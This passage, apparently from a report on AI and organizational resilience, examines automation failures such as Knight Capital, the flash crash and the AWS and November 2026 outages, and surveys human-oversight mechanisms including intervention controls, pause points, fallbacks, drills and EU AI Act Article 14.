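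If linked automated systems leave people too little time to improvise, skill and permission to override are of little use, and AI will make procedures more rigid almost regardless of how an organization is designed. The best-documented failures involve ordinary software rather than AI agents, but they are still useful evidence because agents that act at the same speed would leave people no more time.

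### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after a mistake in a software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the morning in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

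The failure began in Knight's order router, which took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. A function called Power Peg had once done this job. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was full, so the function, if started, would keep sending orders. Knight did not retest it after the change.

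In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code on its order router for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had formerly switched on a function called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On that server, the flag started Power Peg instead of the new code. A customer's order for 500 shares could lead the server to keep buying 500 shares at a time.

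Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that could have warned them. The emails contained the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

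Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code was the only thing keeping the flag from starting Power Peg on those servers. Undoing the latest change is a standard and usually sensible response when a system fails soon after an update, but here it meant that orders arriving at any of the eight servers could set off the same runaway buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

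People and ordinary software caused this loss, without AI. The technicians mistook a new kind of failure for a familiar one, an error critics fear AI agents will also make.

Because trading was so fast, the error cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute. However, Knight's staff had 89 minutes of warnings before the market opened and could have disconnected the router at any point after that without knowing what was wrong. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees in such an incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight was therefore partly responsible for the shortage of time, because its staff spent the available minutes on diagnosis.

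Knight had also failed to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices when the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

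### A five-second pause

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, according to a joint report that September by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a large investor started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This tied the pace of selling to trading volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyers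 have arrived.

During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 p.m. but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because further trades would have moved the price beyond a preset limit. Selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

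The five-second pause was too short for anyone to confer or devise a plan. It worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another, so it is better evidence for automatic halts than for human improvisation.

Pauses worked less well in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that people could assess the situation. Each pause was reasonable on its own, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. Separate pauses can leave sellers with nobody to trade with, a problem that a market-wide pause avoids because it stops buyers and sellers together.

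The software in this case was conventional, and people had chosen the algorithm's settings. American authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to offenses that included placing orders he meant to cancel. How much he contributed is still disputed.

### Two automated processes in conflict

In October 2025, a conflict between two copies of the same program started an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The outage disrupted DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, according to AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. To reach the database, a computer looks up its address in a directory called DNS. AWS changes these addresses constantly as it adds servers or works around broken ones, so it automated the job.

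One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which addresses to use. AWS runs three copies of a second program, the Enactor, which apply the plans independently so that the work continues if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

Suppose Enactor A picks up plan 100, passes the check and then runs into long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produces dozens of newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 140. B then begins its routine cleanup, which deletes plans much older than 140. At the same time, A finally reaches the database's entry and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Nothing prevents this, because A's check is out of date. B's cleanup then deletes plan 100 as obsolete, although it is now the active plan, which leaves the database with no address.

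The plan numbers are invented, but AWS describes this order of events. Each step was a sensible routine. The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

Computers began failing to connect as soon as the addresses disappeared, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, so nobody could have intervened before the harm started. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m., had a partial workaround by 1:15 and restored the records by 2:25.

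Restoring the database exposed a second problem. While the database was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's physical servers could not renew its contact with them. So many renewals were now due that they expired before the software could finish them, and each expired one went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to make things worse, and at 4:14 began improvising with two familiar routines, limiting new work and restarting selected machines. By 5:28 all the servers were back in contact.

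Later that morning, a safety feature added to the disruption. AWS automatically tests its servers and stops sending traffic to any that seem unhealthy. New servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed the tests. This overloaded the testing system, which led another automatic process to take working equipment out of use. The company's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36, which brought the equipment back, and turned the removal process on again that afternoon.

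AWS attributes the outage to a defect in its automation and does not blame AI. After the outage, it disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It could do this only because people had another way to manage the addresses.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of American outages in November 2026 prompted claims that AI was responsible. Email failed for many Microsoft customers on November 12, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide. In the following week, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal communications system. These events have different explanations, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

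The evidence that AI played a part is strongest for the banks and the NSA, where its role was indirect. AI models had been finding software flaws very quickly, and organizations were rushing to patch them before attackers could exploit them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the NSA failure and the bank outages. *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. On November 24, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). His explanation is first-hand but much less detailed than the one AWS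 gave for its failure.

The pressure to patch was real. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a security firm's count of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One executive told the paper that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Forlini also quotes Amit Shah, a software executive, who said that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. A person then still makes the decision, but with too little time and information to catch a mistake.

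Hurrying may still have been right. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. Organizations might gain some time by deciding which patches can wait. Of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363. The true number may be higher, because victims do not detect every attack and attackers will find uses for some flaws later.

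The patching explanation fits the other two failures poorly. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, listed them with the bank outages and applied the same explanation to all of them. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, instead attributes the problem to a hidden defect in Windows software on the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The defect came from a July change that had run for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had tested the change on less powerful servers, where the problem did not appear.

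On November 12, American demand reached its daily peak while some of the servers were out of service and after Microsoft's Teams application had moved its traffic onto the same group. The final report attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, though early accounts blamed an unrelated fault.

When servers locked up, software automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones. Suppose 100 servers share 70 units of traffic, and any server locks up when it has to carry more than 0.85 units. With 14 servers down, the others carry about 0.81 units each and keep working. If four more fail, the remaining 82 have to carry about 0.854 units each, so they all lock up. Redirecting traffic is the right response when one server breaks, but here each redirection made the next failure more likely.

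Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) measured the collapse from outside. Half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost most of their traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft had divided its network into compartments to contain such failures, but the compartments did not stop this one. Restarted servers immediately failed again under the load from phones and computers that had been retrying all night.

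According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to prepare a special fix to restore the earlier code, and then brought servers back in batches. The outage affected customers for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

The grounding of flights began with a router, a device that directs network traffic, in El Dorado, Arkansas. Technicians had tried and failed to install it on October 21. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician "ultimately forced it through" on November 13 despite a flaw in the fiber optic line. The router flooded the network with messages, disrupting radar and communications at 17 control centers.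 *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, puts more of the blame on an incompatibility between two types of router. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves AI.

The national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told a House committee on November 18 that nothing so far indicated the November outages were related.

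### Where the time went

In most of these failures, people had little or no time to prevent the initial damage but hours to limit or repair it.

| Failure | Main cause | Time before serious harm | Who or what could stop it | Way around the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A missed server and ordinary software | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then very little | Knight's staff, by disconnecting the router | Available, but with no guidance on when to use it |
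| Flash crash, 2010 | Trading algorithms and the settings people chose | About 13 minutes of selling before the pause | The exchange's software | Traders could hold back or cancel orders |
| AWS, 2025 | Conflicting automation | None | Engineers, after it had begun | Restoring the records by hand |
| Microsoft email, 2026 | A hidden software defect | Minutes | Nobody, at that speed | None for email, though Teams had another route |
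| Grounded flights, 2026 | A forced installation and incompatible routers | Too little to protect the network | The FAA, by keeping planes on the ground | Holding departures until technicians had fixed the network |

FAA officials stopped departures before anyone understood the fault, whereas Knight left its router running while technicians investigated. This difference had little to do with speed. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., nearly five hours after the trouble started. The delay was hard on passengers, but stopping departures gave technicians time to work without putting more planes at risk.

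Stopping is a good first move only when the stopped system is safe. A plane at the gate is safe, and a market can close for a few seconds. An email service or database that stops has already failed its users, so engineers at Microsoft and AWS could not gain time by stopping them. A Patriot crew facing a real missile could not gain time by stopping either. An organization that delegates such work to AI has more reason to worry about lost time than one whose work can wait.

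Manual intervention also has to work at the scale of the failure, and people who can repair an automated process often can't take over its work. AWS could restore one set of addresses by hand, but no staff could do the automation's daily job for long, because the database service alone has hundreds of thousands of address records. Waymo had a similar problem of scale, and its staff could not respond to every waiting car.

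### When automation contains the damage

Automation also stops failures that people would be too slow to catch. The exchange's five-second pause is the clearest case, because nobody could have recognized the loop in those trades and halted it in time. Knight had software that automatically shut down some strategies at one of its trading groups when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing comparable on the router. The SEC's main complaint was that Knight relied on people to watch its positions when the rule required controls that blocked excessive orders automatically, so in this respect Knight had too little automation.

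Published accounts of disasters are also a biased sample, because a company has little reason to write a public report when software moves traffic away from a broken server and no customer notices. AWS says its address automation was designed to recover from many kinds of problem, and it presumably did so many times without anyone outside the company hearing about it. A fair comparison would count the failures that automation contained as well as those it spread.

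Manual work is not necessarily safer than automation. The 2017 Amazon S3 outage began when an AWS employee, following an established playbook, tried to remove a few servers from a billing system but entered part of the command incorrectly and removed far more, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.

Automatic protection seems to work best against the kinds of failure its designers anticipated. During the 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had also set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. The system did respond, but with wrong information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Microsoft's traffic redirection had the same weakness, since it was suited to the loss of a few servers, not to a defect they all shared.

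AI agents might do better, because they can consider evidence that a fixed safeguard ignores. Amazon's agent for Kiro posted its diagnosis of the stalled answers in under 14 minutes, while AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the 2025 outage to the missing addresses. The two problems may not have been equally hard, though. An agent at Knight could have read the first "Power Peg disabled" message at 8:01 and investigated why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. But if it had mistaken the failure for an ordinary bad update, and had permission to act, it could have removed the new code from the seven good servers within seconds of the market's opening.

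## How oversight can keep improvisation possible

Stopping flights gave the FAA time to repair its network, but stopping an email service or a power grid would leave its users without service. Operators of such systems therefore need ways to change an automated procedure while it runs. Researchers have proposed many such safeguards, along with drills and reviews to keep people able to use them. Most of the support for these proposals comes from argument, accident reports or experiments on single decisions, because researchers can rarely observe an organization using a safeguard in a real crisis.

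### Stepping in without shutting down

Some trucks have a brake assistant that slows them automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. It may brake needlessly when a car merges close in front, so some drivers switch it off near highway entrances, and occasionally they forget to switch it on again. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) suggests a button that would suspend the assistant for a set time. The assistant would then come back on and signal that it was on again. Herrmann calls a system intervenable if its controls give people the full range of such temporary changes.

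During an intervention, the system stays active in the background and can resume at once, unlike after an emergency stop. People hesitate to press a stop button when restarting is slow and expensive, so they may let a bad process continue or find an unofficial way around it. An intervention is also temporary, unlike a permanent reconfiguration. For example, a knob on an office coffee machine might make one cup stronger without changing the next person's coffee.

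Herrmann ranks interventions by how much mental effort they require.

| Level | What the user does | Example in an automated warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects or postpones a decision | Holds one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Changes a single decision | Alters the quantity in one order |
| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the current case | Stops treating certain goods as urgent |
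| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Avoids one route to find out whether deliveries arrive sooner |
| 5 | Changes them for certain future cases | Delays some types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. If it is right, people under stress will probably manage the lower levels best, so an organization should make those levels the easiest to reach.

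Everyone affected needs to know when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control in the meantime. If a homeowner overrides a burglar alarm, the security company must be able to confirm that the homeowner did it. The automatic return to normal is harder to get right in a crisis. It protects drivers who forget to switch the brake assistant back on, but a timer set for ordinary exceptions could return control to the AI while the bridge is still out.

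Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete set of such controls, and that they are hard to test because researchers cannot reproduce exceptional problems on demand. Waymo's new way of marking a whole district as blacked out is close to a level 3 intervention, because it changes the information the cars use without stopping the service.

### Pause points and partial options

A pause point is a place in a procedure where work stops until someone confirms that it should continue. A partial option is a smaller version of a plan, prepared in advance. Both help a leader who would otherwise have to accept or reject the whole plan. Conrad's fifth day of mobilization worked somewhat like a pause point, because until then he could redirect the trains without losing much time. Nicholas wanted a partial option, but his staff had none that would still let Russia mobilize fully a few days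 later.

The company with the insulin shortage could let its agent plan freely and reserve trucks, but require approval before anyone loads them. Canceling a reservation does little harm, but recalling a truck after a day on the road could leave hospitals without insulin. The company could also send a smaller first load while staff counted the northern warehouse's stock.

In a brief for Erskine's collection, Renic recommends deciding where pause points should go by testing AI systems for the points at which people can no longer exercise meaningful control. A virtual reality exercise could present the same decision at several speeds and show at which speed the quality of the decision collapses. For Renic, control includes both the ability to override an action and the inclination to think about whether it is right. An organization would then have to protect the time it had set aside for pauses,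 because managers may gradually shorten checks that seldom find anything, as Erskine and Davis warn.

Partial options cost money to maintain, and they decay without upkeep, as Germany's eastern plan had by 1914. A badly designed partial option can also be worse than none. Russia's generals believed this about partial mobilization because they expected it to disrupt a full one. The evidence for both measures is mostly historical, and it shows what leaders lacked more clearly than how much a better-prepared plan would have helped them.

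### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause costs c in every case, counting staff time and delay. In a share q of cases, the AI's plan contains a serious mistake. The reviewer detects it with probability d, and catching it averts a loss L. On average, the pause pays for itself when

q × d × L > c

The following numbers are invented. A company's agent reroutes shipments, and a person reviews each plan for 20 minutes. Every minute of delay costs $10, so c is $200. One plan in 100 contains a serious mistake, which would cost $50,000. A practiced reviewer catches 60 percent of these mistakes, so each pause prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300, a net gain of $100.

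Loss of skill lowers d. If an out-of-practice reviewer detects only 30 percent of the mistakes, the pause averts $150 in losses, which is less than it costs. With these costs, the reviewer has to detect at least 40 percent for the pause to break even.

Delay raises c. Suppose the reviewer receives 12 plans at once during a storm. The reviewer finishes the first after 20 minutes and the last after four hours. The average delay is 130 minutes, which makes c $1,300. Unfamiliar conditions also make mistakes more common, so assume q rises to 5 percent.

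| Situation (invented numbers) | q | d | Average loss averted | c | Result per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, practiced reviewer | 1% | 0.6 | $300 | $200 | Gains $100 |
| Ordinary day, reviewer out of practice | 1% | 0.3 | $150 | $200 | Loses $50 |
| Storm, practiced reviewer | 5% | 0.6 | $1,500 | $1,300 | Gains $200 |
| Storm, reviewer out of practice | 5% | 0.3 | $750 | $1,300 | Loses $550 |
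| Storm, practiced reviewer, only three plans reviewed | 16% | 0.6 | $4,800 | $400 | Gains $4,400 |

In the last row, the agent flags three of the 12 plans as unusual, and those three account for 80 percent of the expected mistakes. Reviewing only them gains $13,200 in total, compared with $2,400 for reviewing all 12, even though it leaves a fifth of the expected mistakes unreviewed. The company therefore gains a lot from knowing which plans to pause, provided the flags are reliable.

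The formula leaves out the losses from good plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects. An average is also a poor guide when the loss might be a patient's death or a war. In such cases, an organization may reasonably accept pauses that cause more losses than they prevent in a typical year.

### Who may suspend a procedure

A pause point is useless if nobody has the authority to act on what the reviewer finds. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) makes the same point about monitoring, and recommends that high-stakes work have an explicit place for human review and a clear route for uncertain cases. It cites the US standards agency NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for ways to override a system and to recover from incidents.

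Jenny Davis argues, in a brief for Erskine's collection, that decisions about going to war need "experts-in-the-loop", such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, because people whose skills are mainly technical cannot judge the consequences. Davis would give these experts basic training in AI and keep testing their knowledge of their own field. Similarly, when a company uses an AI agent to ship insulin, the engineer who knows how to suspend the agent may not know how long a hospital can wait for a delivery, as a pharmacist would. The company's rule for suspending the agent should probably name both someone who understands the harm and someone who can carry out the order.

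The named person may be asleep or busy with another emergency. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may look well coordinated but be fragile if every hard case goes to the same specialist. Fire departments deal with this by rehearsing how to hand over command, and an organization could likewise name deputies and practice handing over to them.

Employees need support from colleagues and managers as well as formal permission. Herrmann thinks many employees will dare to reject an AI system's recommendation only if the organization protects or encourages them. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 51 manufacturing teams by the management scholar Amy Edmondson, which found that teams whose members felt safe speaking up also did more to learn from their work. The study found an association and did not involve AI. Managers who protect people who suspend a procedure will have to accept some needless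 delays, because some of those people will be wrong.

### Recognizing unfamiliar cases and changing modes

An AI agent could ask for help whenever a case seems to fall outside its procedure. This would address Hochstein's worry about agents that persist with failing repairs, but only if the agent can tell that the case is new.

Organizations can also use warning signs that do not depend on the agent's judgment. Waymo's new alert for sudden jumps in confirmation requests is one example. A shipping company might count how many plans its agent has changed in the past hour, or how many deliveries have failed twice. If the agent normally changes five plans an hour, a jump to 40 suggests something unusual is happening, even if the agent describes every case as routine. Such signals miss a new problem that affects only one case, and a threshold set too low will produce false alarms.

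The organization then needs a different way of working to switch to. Sharma and Pursiainen match their four arrangements for AI in critical infrastructure, which range from full automation to human command, to particular sectors:

- **Energy:** People supervise robots that inspect pipelines and transmission towers or approve their actions, and take command in a large outage.
- **Transport:** People supervise routine operation, and approve or direct what happens in an emergency.
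- **Hospitals:** Human approval is the default because errors can kill, and people take command of ethically sensitive decisions.
- **Space:** Machines run routine operations because communication is slow, while people make the strategic choices for the mission.

Whether people approve a system's actions or only supervise it matters most in a crisis, when waiting for approval can cause delay and supervision alone can let mistakes through. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on recent international technical standards to argue that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

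Taking control is difficult for someone who has just received 200 alerts. Sharma and Pursiainen want systems to filter information so that operators see only what is most relevant. Filtering helps with overload, but it also gives the software more influence over what people notice, and it may remove unusual details first. A control room could reduce this risk by having one person look through the unfiltered data while the others use the summary.

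Another approach is to limit in advance what an AI system's output may be used for. Benjamin Zala, a scholar of international politics, suggests in Erskine's collection that nuclear states restrict the uses of AI-assisted early warning. For instance, a military could use such a warning to calculate how to evade an attack. A false alarm would then cause a needless maneuver, which is far less serious than a needless missile launch.

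### Manual fallbacks and drills without AI

A fallback lets an organization continue its essential work when the AI fails or someone suspends it. Müller and colleagues say that the people who build AI into an organization's decisions need emergency plans for shutting it down, especially if several processes depend on it. The plan has to cover those processes too. Otherwise, a hospital might turn off its scheduling agent while the pharmacy's system keeps preparing drugs for the old schedule.

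A manual fallback can rarely match the automation's full output, as AWS's hundreds of thousands of address records show. It is more realistic for staff to plan a smaller service beforehand. The insulin supplier might handle only urgent medicines by hand and let other deliveries wait. For that, it would need a printed list of hospitals, stock levels no more than a day old, and drivers who know whom to call.

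Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing both with the AI unavailable and with it giving degraded answers. The second exercise is harder, because people first have to notice that something is wrong. They also suggest giving less experienced staff occasional tasks without AI, to find out whether using it has helped them learn or hidden a loss of skill.

Organizations probably need to repeat drills regularly. Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies of workplace programs that train people to cope with stress and setbacks. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations soon after training but only 0.07 at later follow-ups. Those programs did not teach people to work without AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to how quickly a drill's effects would fade.

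If ten engineers practice for two hours a month, the company gives up 240 hours of work a year. Practicing on real cases also slows service. A simulator avoids that but may leave out the complications that make a real failure hard. Neither Müller and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a trial comparing organizations with and without such drills.

### Deciding what not to automate

An organization can avoid some of these problems by leaving a job to people. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a protocol for deciding this before anyone commits to automation. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander and designed the protocol mainly for financial services. A job has to pass five tests, called gates, in order. The first concerns savings, and each of the others uses a risk score from 0 to 1 that must stay below 0.70.

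| Gate | What the organization assesses | Outcome if the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent | Keep the human role |
| 2 | How much unwritten knowledge would disappear | Keep the human role |
| 3 | How much harder it would be to withstand and recover from failures | Keep the human role |
| 4 | Whether regulators require, or may later require, human oversight | AI does the work under human supervision |
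| 5 | How much trust among customers and staff would suffer | AI assists and a person decides |

A job that passes every gate still needs human supervision if a weighted average of its four risk scores reaches 0.60. This rule covers jobs with several moderate risks but no severe one.

One worked example is the first assessment of failures in running computer services. Automating it would save 50 percent, and little unwritten knowledge would be lost, but it scores 0.82 at the third gate. There is no manual fallback, the organization can tolerate only an hour of downtime, and five other automated systems depend on the work. Under the protocol, people therefore continue to do it.

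Adding a manual fallback would lower the score by 0.10, to 0.72, which still fails. If the organization also reduced the number of dependent systems from five to four, the score would fall to 0.66, which passes. An organization could use calculations like these to fix weaknesses before it automates. It could also adjust a few answers until it got the result it wanted, a danger that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge. They propose that someone sign every change to the weights and thresholds, but analysts can also disagree about the answers, and nobody has yet measured how often they do.

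One part of the scoring seems to be the wrong way round. If the people doing a job detect new kinds of threat, the job scores about 0.17 lower at the third gate, which makes it easier to automate. Those are surely the people an organization would most want to keep for a crisis.

The protocol also has no middle option for a job that fails this gate. In Amazon's arrangement for Kiro, an agent investigates and an engineer decides. That would count as AI assistance, which the protocol recommends only for jobs that fail on trust.

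Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also track what they call automation debt, which builds up when an organization automates many steps that each looked safe. They measure the share of a process's working time that is automated and issue a warning at 80 percent, unless a regulation requires a person at one of the steps. A bank that automated all five steps of its loan process would get the warning unless the law required a person to supervise one of them. A person the bank kept there voluntarily would not cancel the warning, even though that person might do the job better than a legally required reviewer who approves everything.

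The weights reflect a consensus within the lab and are not Santander's official policy. The examples are simplified profiles. A study comparing the protocol's recommendations with past automation decisions has not yet produced results. For now, the protocol is most useful as a checklist, because it prompts managers to ask about fallbacks and dependent systems while they can still change the plan.

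### A standing challenge function

Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, wants governments to assign people to question AI-assisted intelligence continually. In a brief for Erskine's collection, Heng recommends that Australia build this "challenge function" into the part of its defense establishment that compares the country's strength with that of possible adversaries. The challengers would examine both the AI's analysis and how analysts work with it. Heng wants this questioning to become routine before a crisis, and would train staff to think through several possible futures.

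In autumn 1962, a team of challengers might have asked what they would expect to see in Cuba if the intelligence board was wrong to conclude that the Soviets would not send offensive missiles. The answer could have supported an earlier reconnaissance flight over western Cuba. With an AI forecast, challengers could rerun the model without one source of data or ask which past cases the forecast resembled least.

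Experiments on individuals offer some indirect support. Liu and colleagues describe one with 199 participants, in which designs that forced people to think harder about an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation, though people liked these designs less. In another experiment, physicians read chest X-rays less accurately when they received wrong advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Challengers should therefore examine human advice as closely as AI advice.

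A challenge team takes skilled people away from other work, and most of the conclusions it questions will be right. Officials may get used to its objections and stop listening. Critics' accounts of Israel before October 7, 2023, suggest that dissent achieves little if superiors can dismiss it without giving a reason. A government could require a written answer to each serious challenge, though writing the answers would also take time in a crisis.

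### Recording exceptions and revising the procedure

After its 2011 error, Knight Capital fixed only the system that had failed. A record of exceptions can help an organization look for problems beyond the immediate fault, if someone is assigned to read it. Herrmann wants people to note why they intervened, and teams to discuss the results with supervisors. If truck drivers suspend the brake assistant at every highway entrance, the manufacturer should change how the assistant behaves there, but it need not change it if they do so only once a year.

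How often an exception occurs is a sensible guide in everyday work but a poor one in crises, which may expose a serious flaw only once. Herrmann does recommend asking, even after a single intervention, what information the system would have needed to avoid it. Organizations could also prioritize exceptions that nearly caused serious harm. Liu and colleagues suggest tracking near misses, overrides and recovery times alongside productivity, which would make good average results less likely to hide a dangerous case.

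Not every successful exception should become a rule. Coast Guard inspectors were right to let boats exceed their passenger limits on September 11, but a permanent increase would have made ordinary trips less safe. It would make more sense to write down who may lift the limit and what they should check first.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks recommends in Erskine's collection that defense departments be open about their reviews of military AI errors, and suggests reviews of civilian casualties as a model. Outsiders could then check whether the departments had learned anything. But publishing details may help an enemy, or discourage the candor that Li and Zhao want to protect.

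### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these measures a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components in critical infrastructure among these systems. The act regulates civilian AI, so it would not apply to a weapon like the Patriot.

The European Commission's *Article 14* says the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it with a button or something similar. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the stop button should halt the system in a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen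 add that overseers need suitable competence, training and authority, and that the system may need built-in limits it cannot override.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The 2027 date also applies to safety components in critical infrastructure.

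The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the update, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without the others, companies have less guidance on what counts as adequate oversight.

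Article 14 of the EU AI Act says overseers must be able to override a single output as well as stop the system, so they need not shut everything down to reject one decision. But it doesn't require regular drills to maintain these abilities. It also expects an emergency stop to leave the system in a safe state, which is hard to define for a service that people cannot do without.

### Reviews that become a formality

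A company may comply with such a law by having a person sit at a screen and approve everything. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about an AI system once someone looks over its work. The Patriot's operators gave the Army roughly this kind of "positive human control."

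Organizations can test whether their reviewers are doing more than that. Liu and colleagues recommend training exercises that include plausible mistakes, and a company could occasionally plant mistakes in real reviews too, with a safeguard to keep anyone from carrying out the faulty plans. If a reviewer catches three out of 20 planted mistakes, d is about 0.15. In the shipping example, the average pause on an ordinary day would then avert only $75 in losses and cost $200. The company would have to retrain the reviewer, allow more time or drop the review. The test is imperfect because reviewers may learn to recognize planted mistakes, and mistakes a manager can invent may be easier to spot than those in a real crisis.

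### Governance that is too slow

Osoba raises the opposite concern in Erskine's collection. In Osoba's hypothetical case, inefficient checks on a state's use of AI slow its decisions and weaken deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has promised to defend an island that a rival could seize in 36 hours. The state needs 24 hours to decide and six to act, so it can respond in time. If a new review adds 12 hours, the response will come six hours too late. A rival that knows this has less reason to believe the promise and may attack.

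The scenario does not show how often reviews would have this effect. Osoba still favors programs for the responsible use of AI, and argues that even a simple one may help create a culture of accountability. He recommends balancing accountability against speed and running regular exercises in which a team looks for weaknesses the AI has introduced. The Air Force's 2003 order barring Patriot crews from firing without its approval illustrates his concern.

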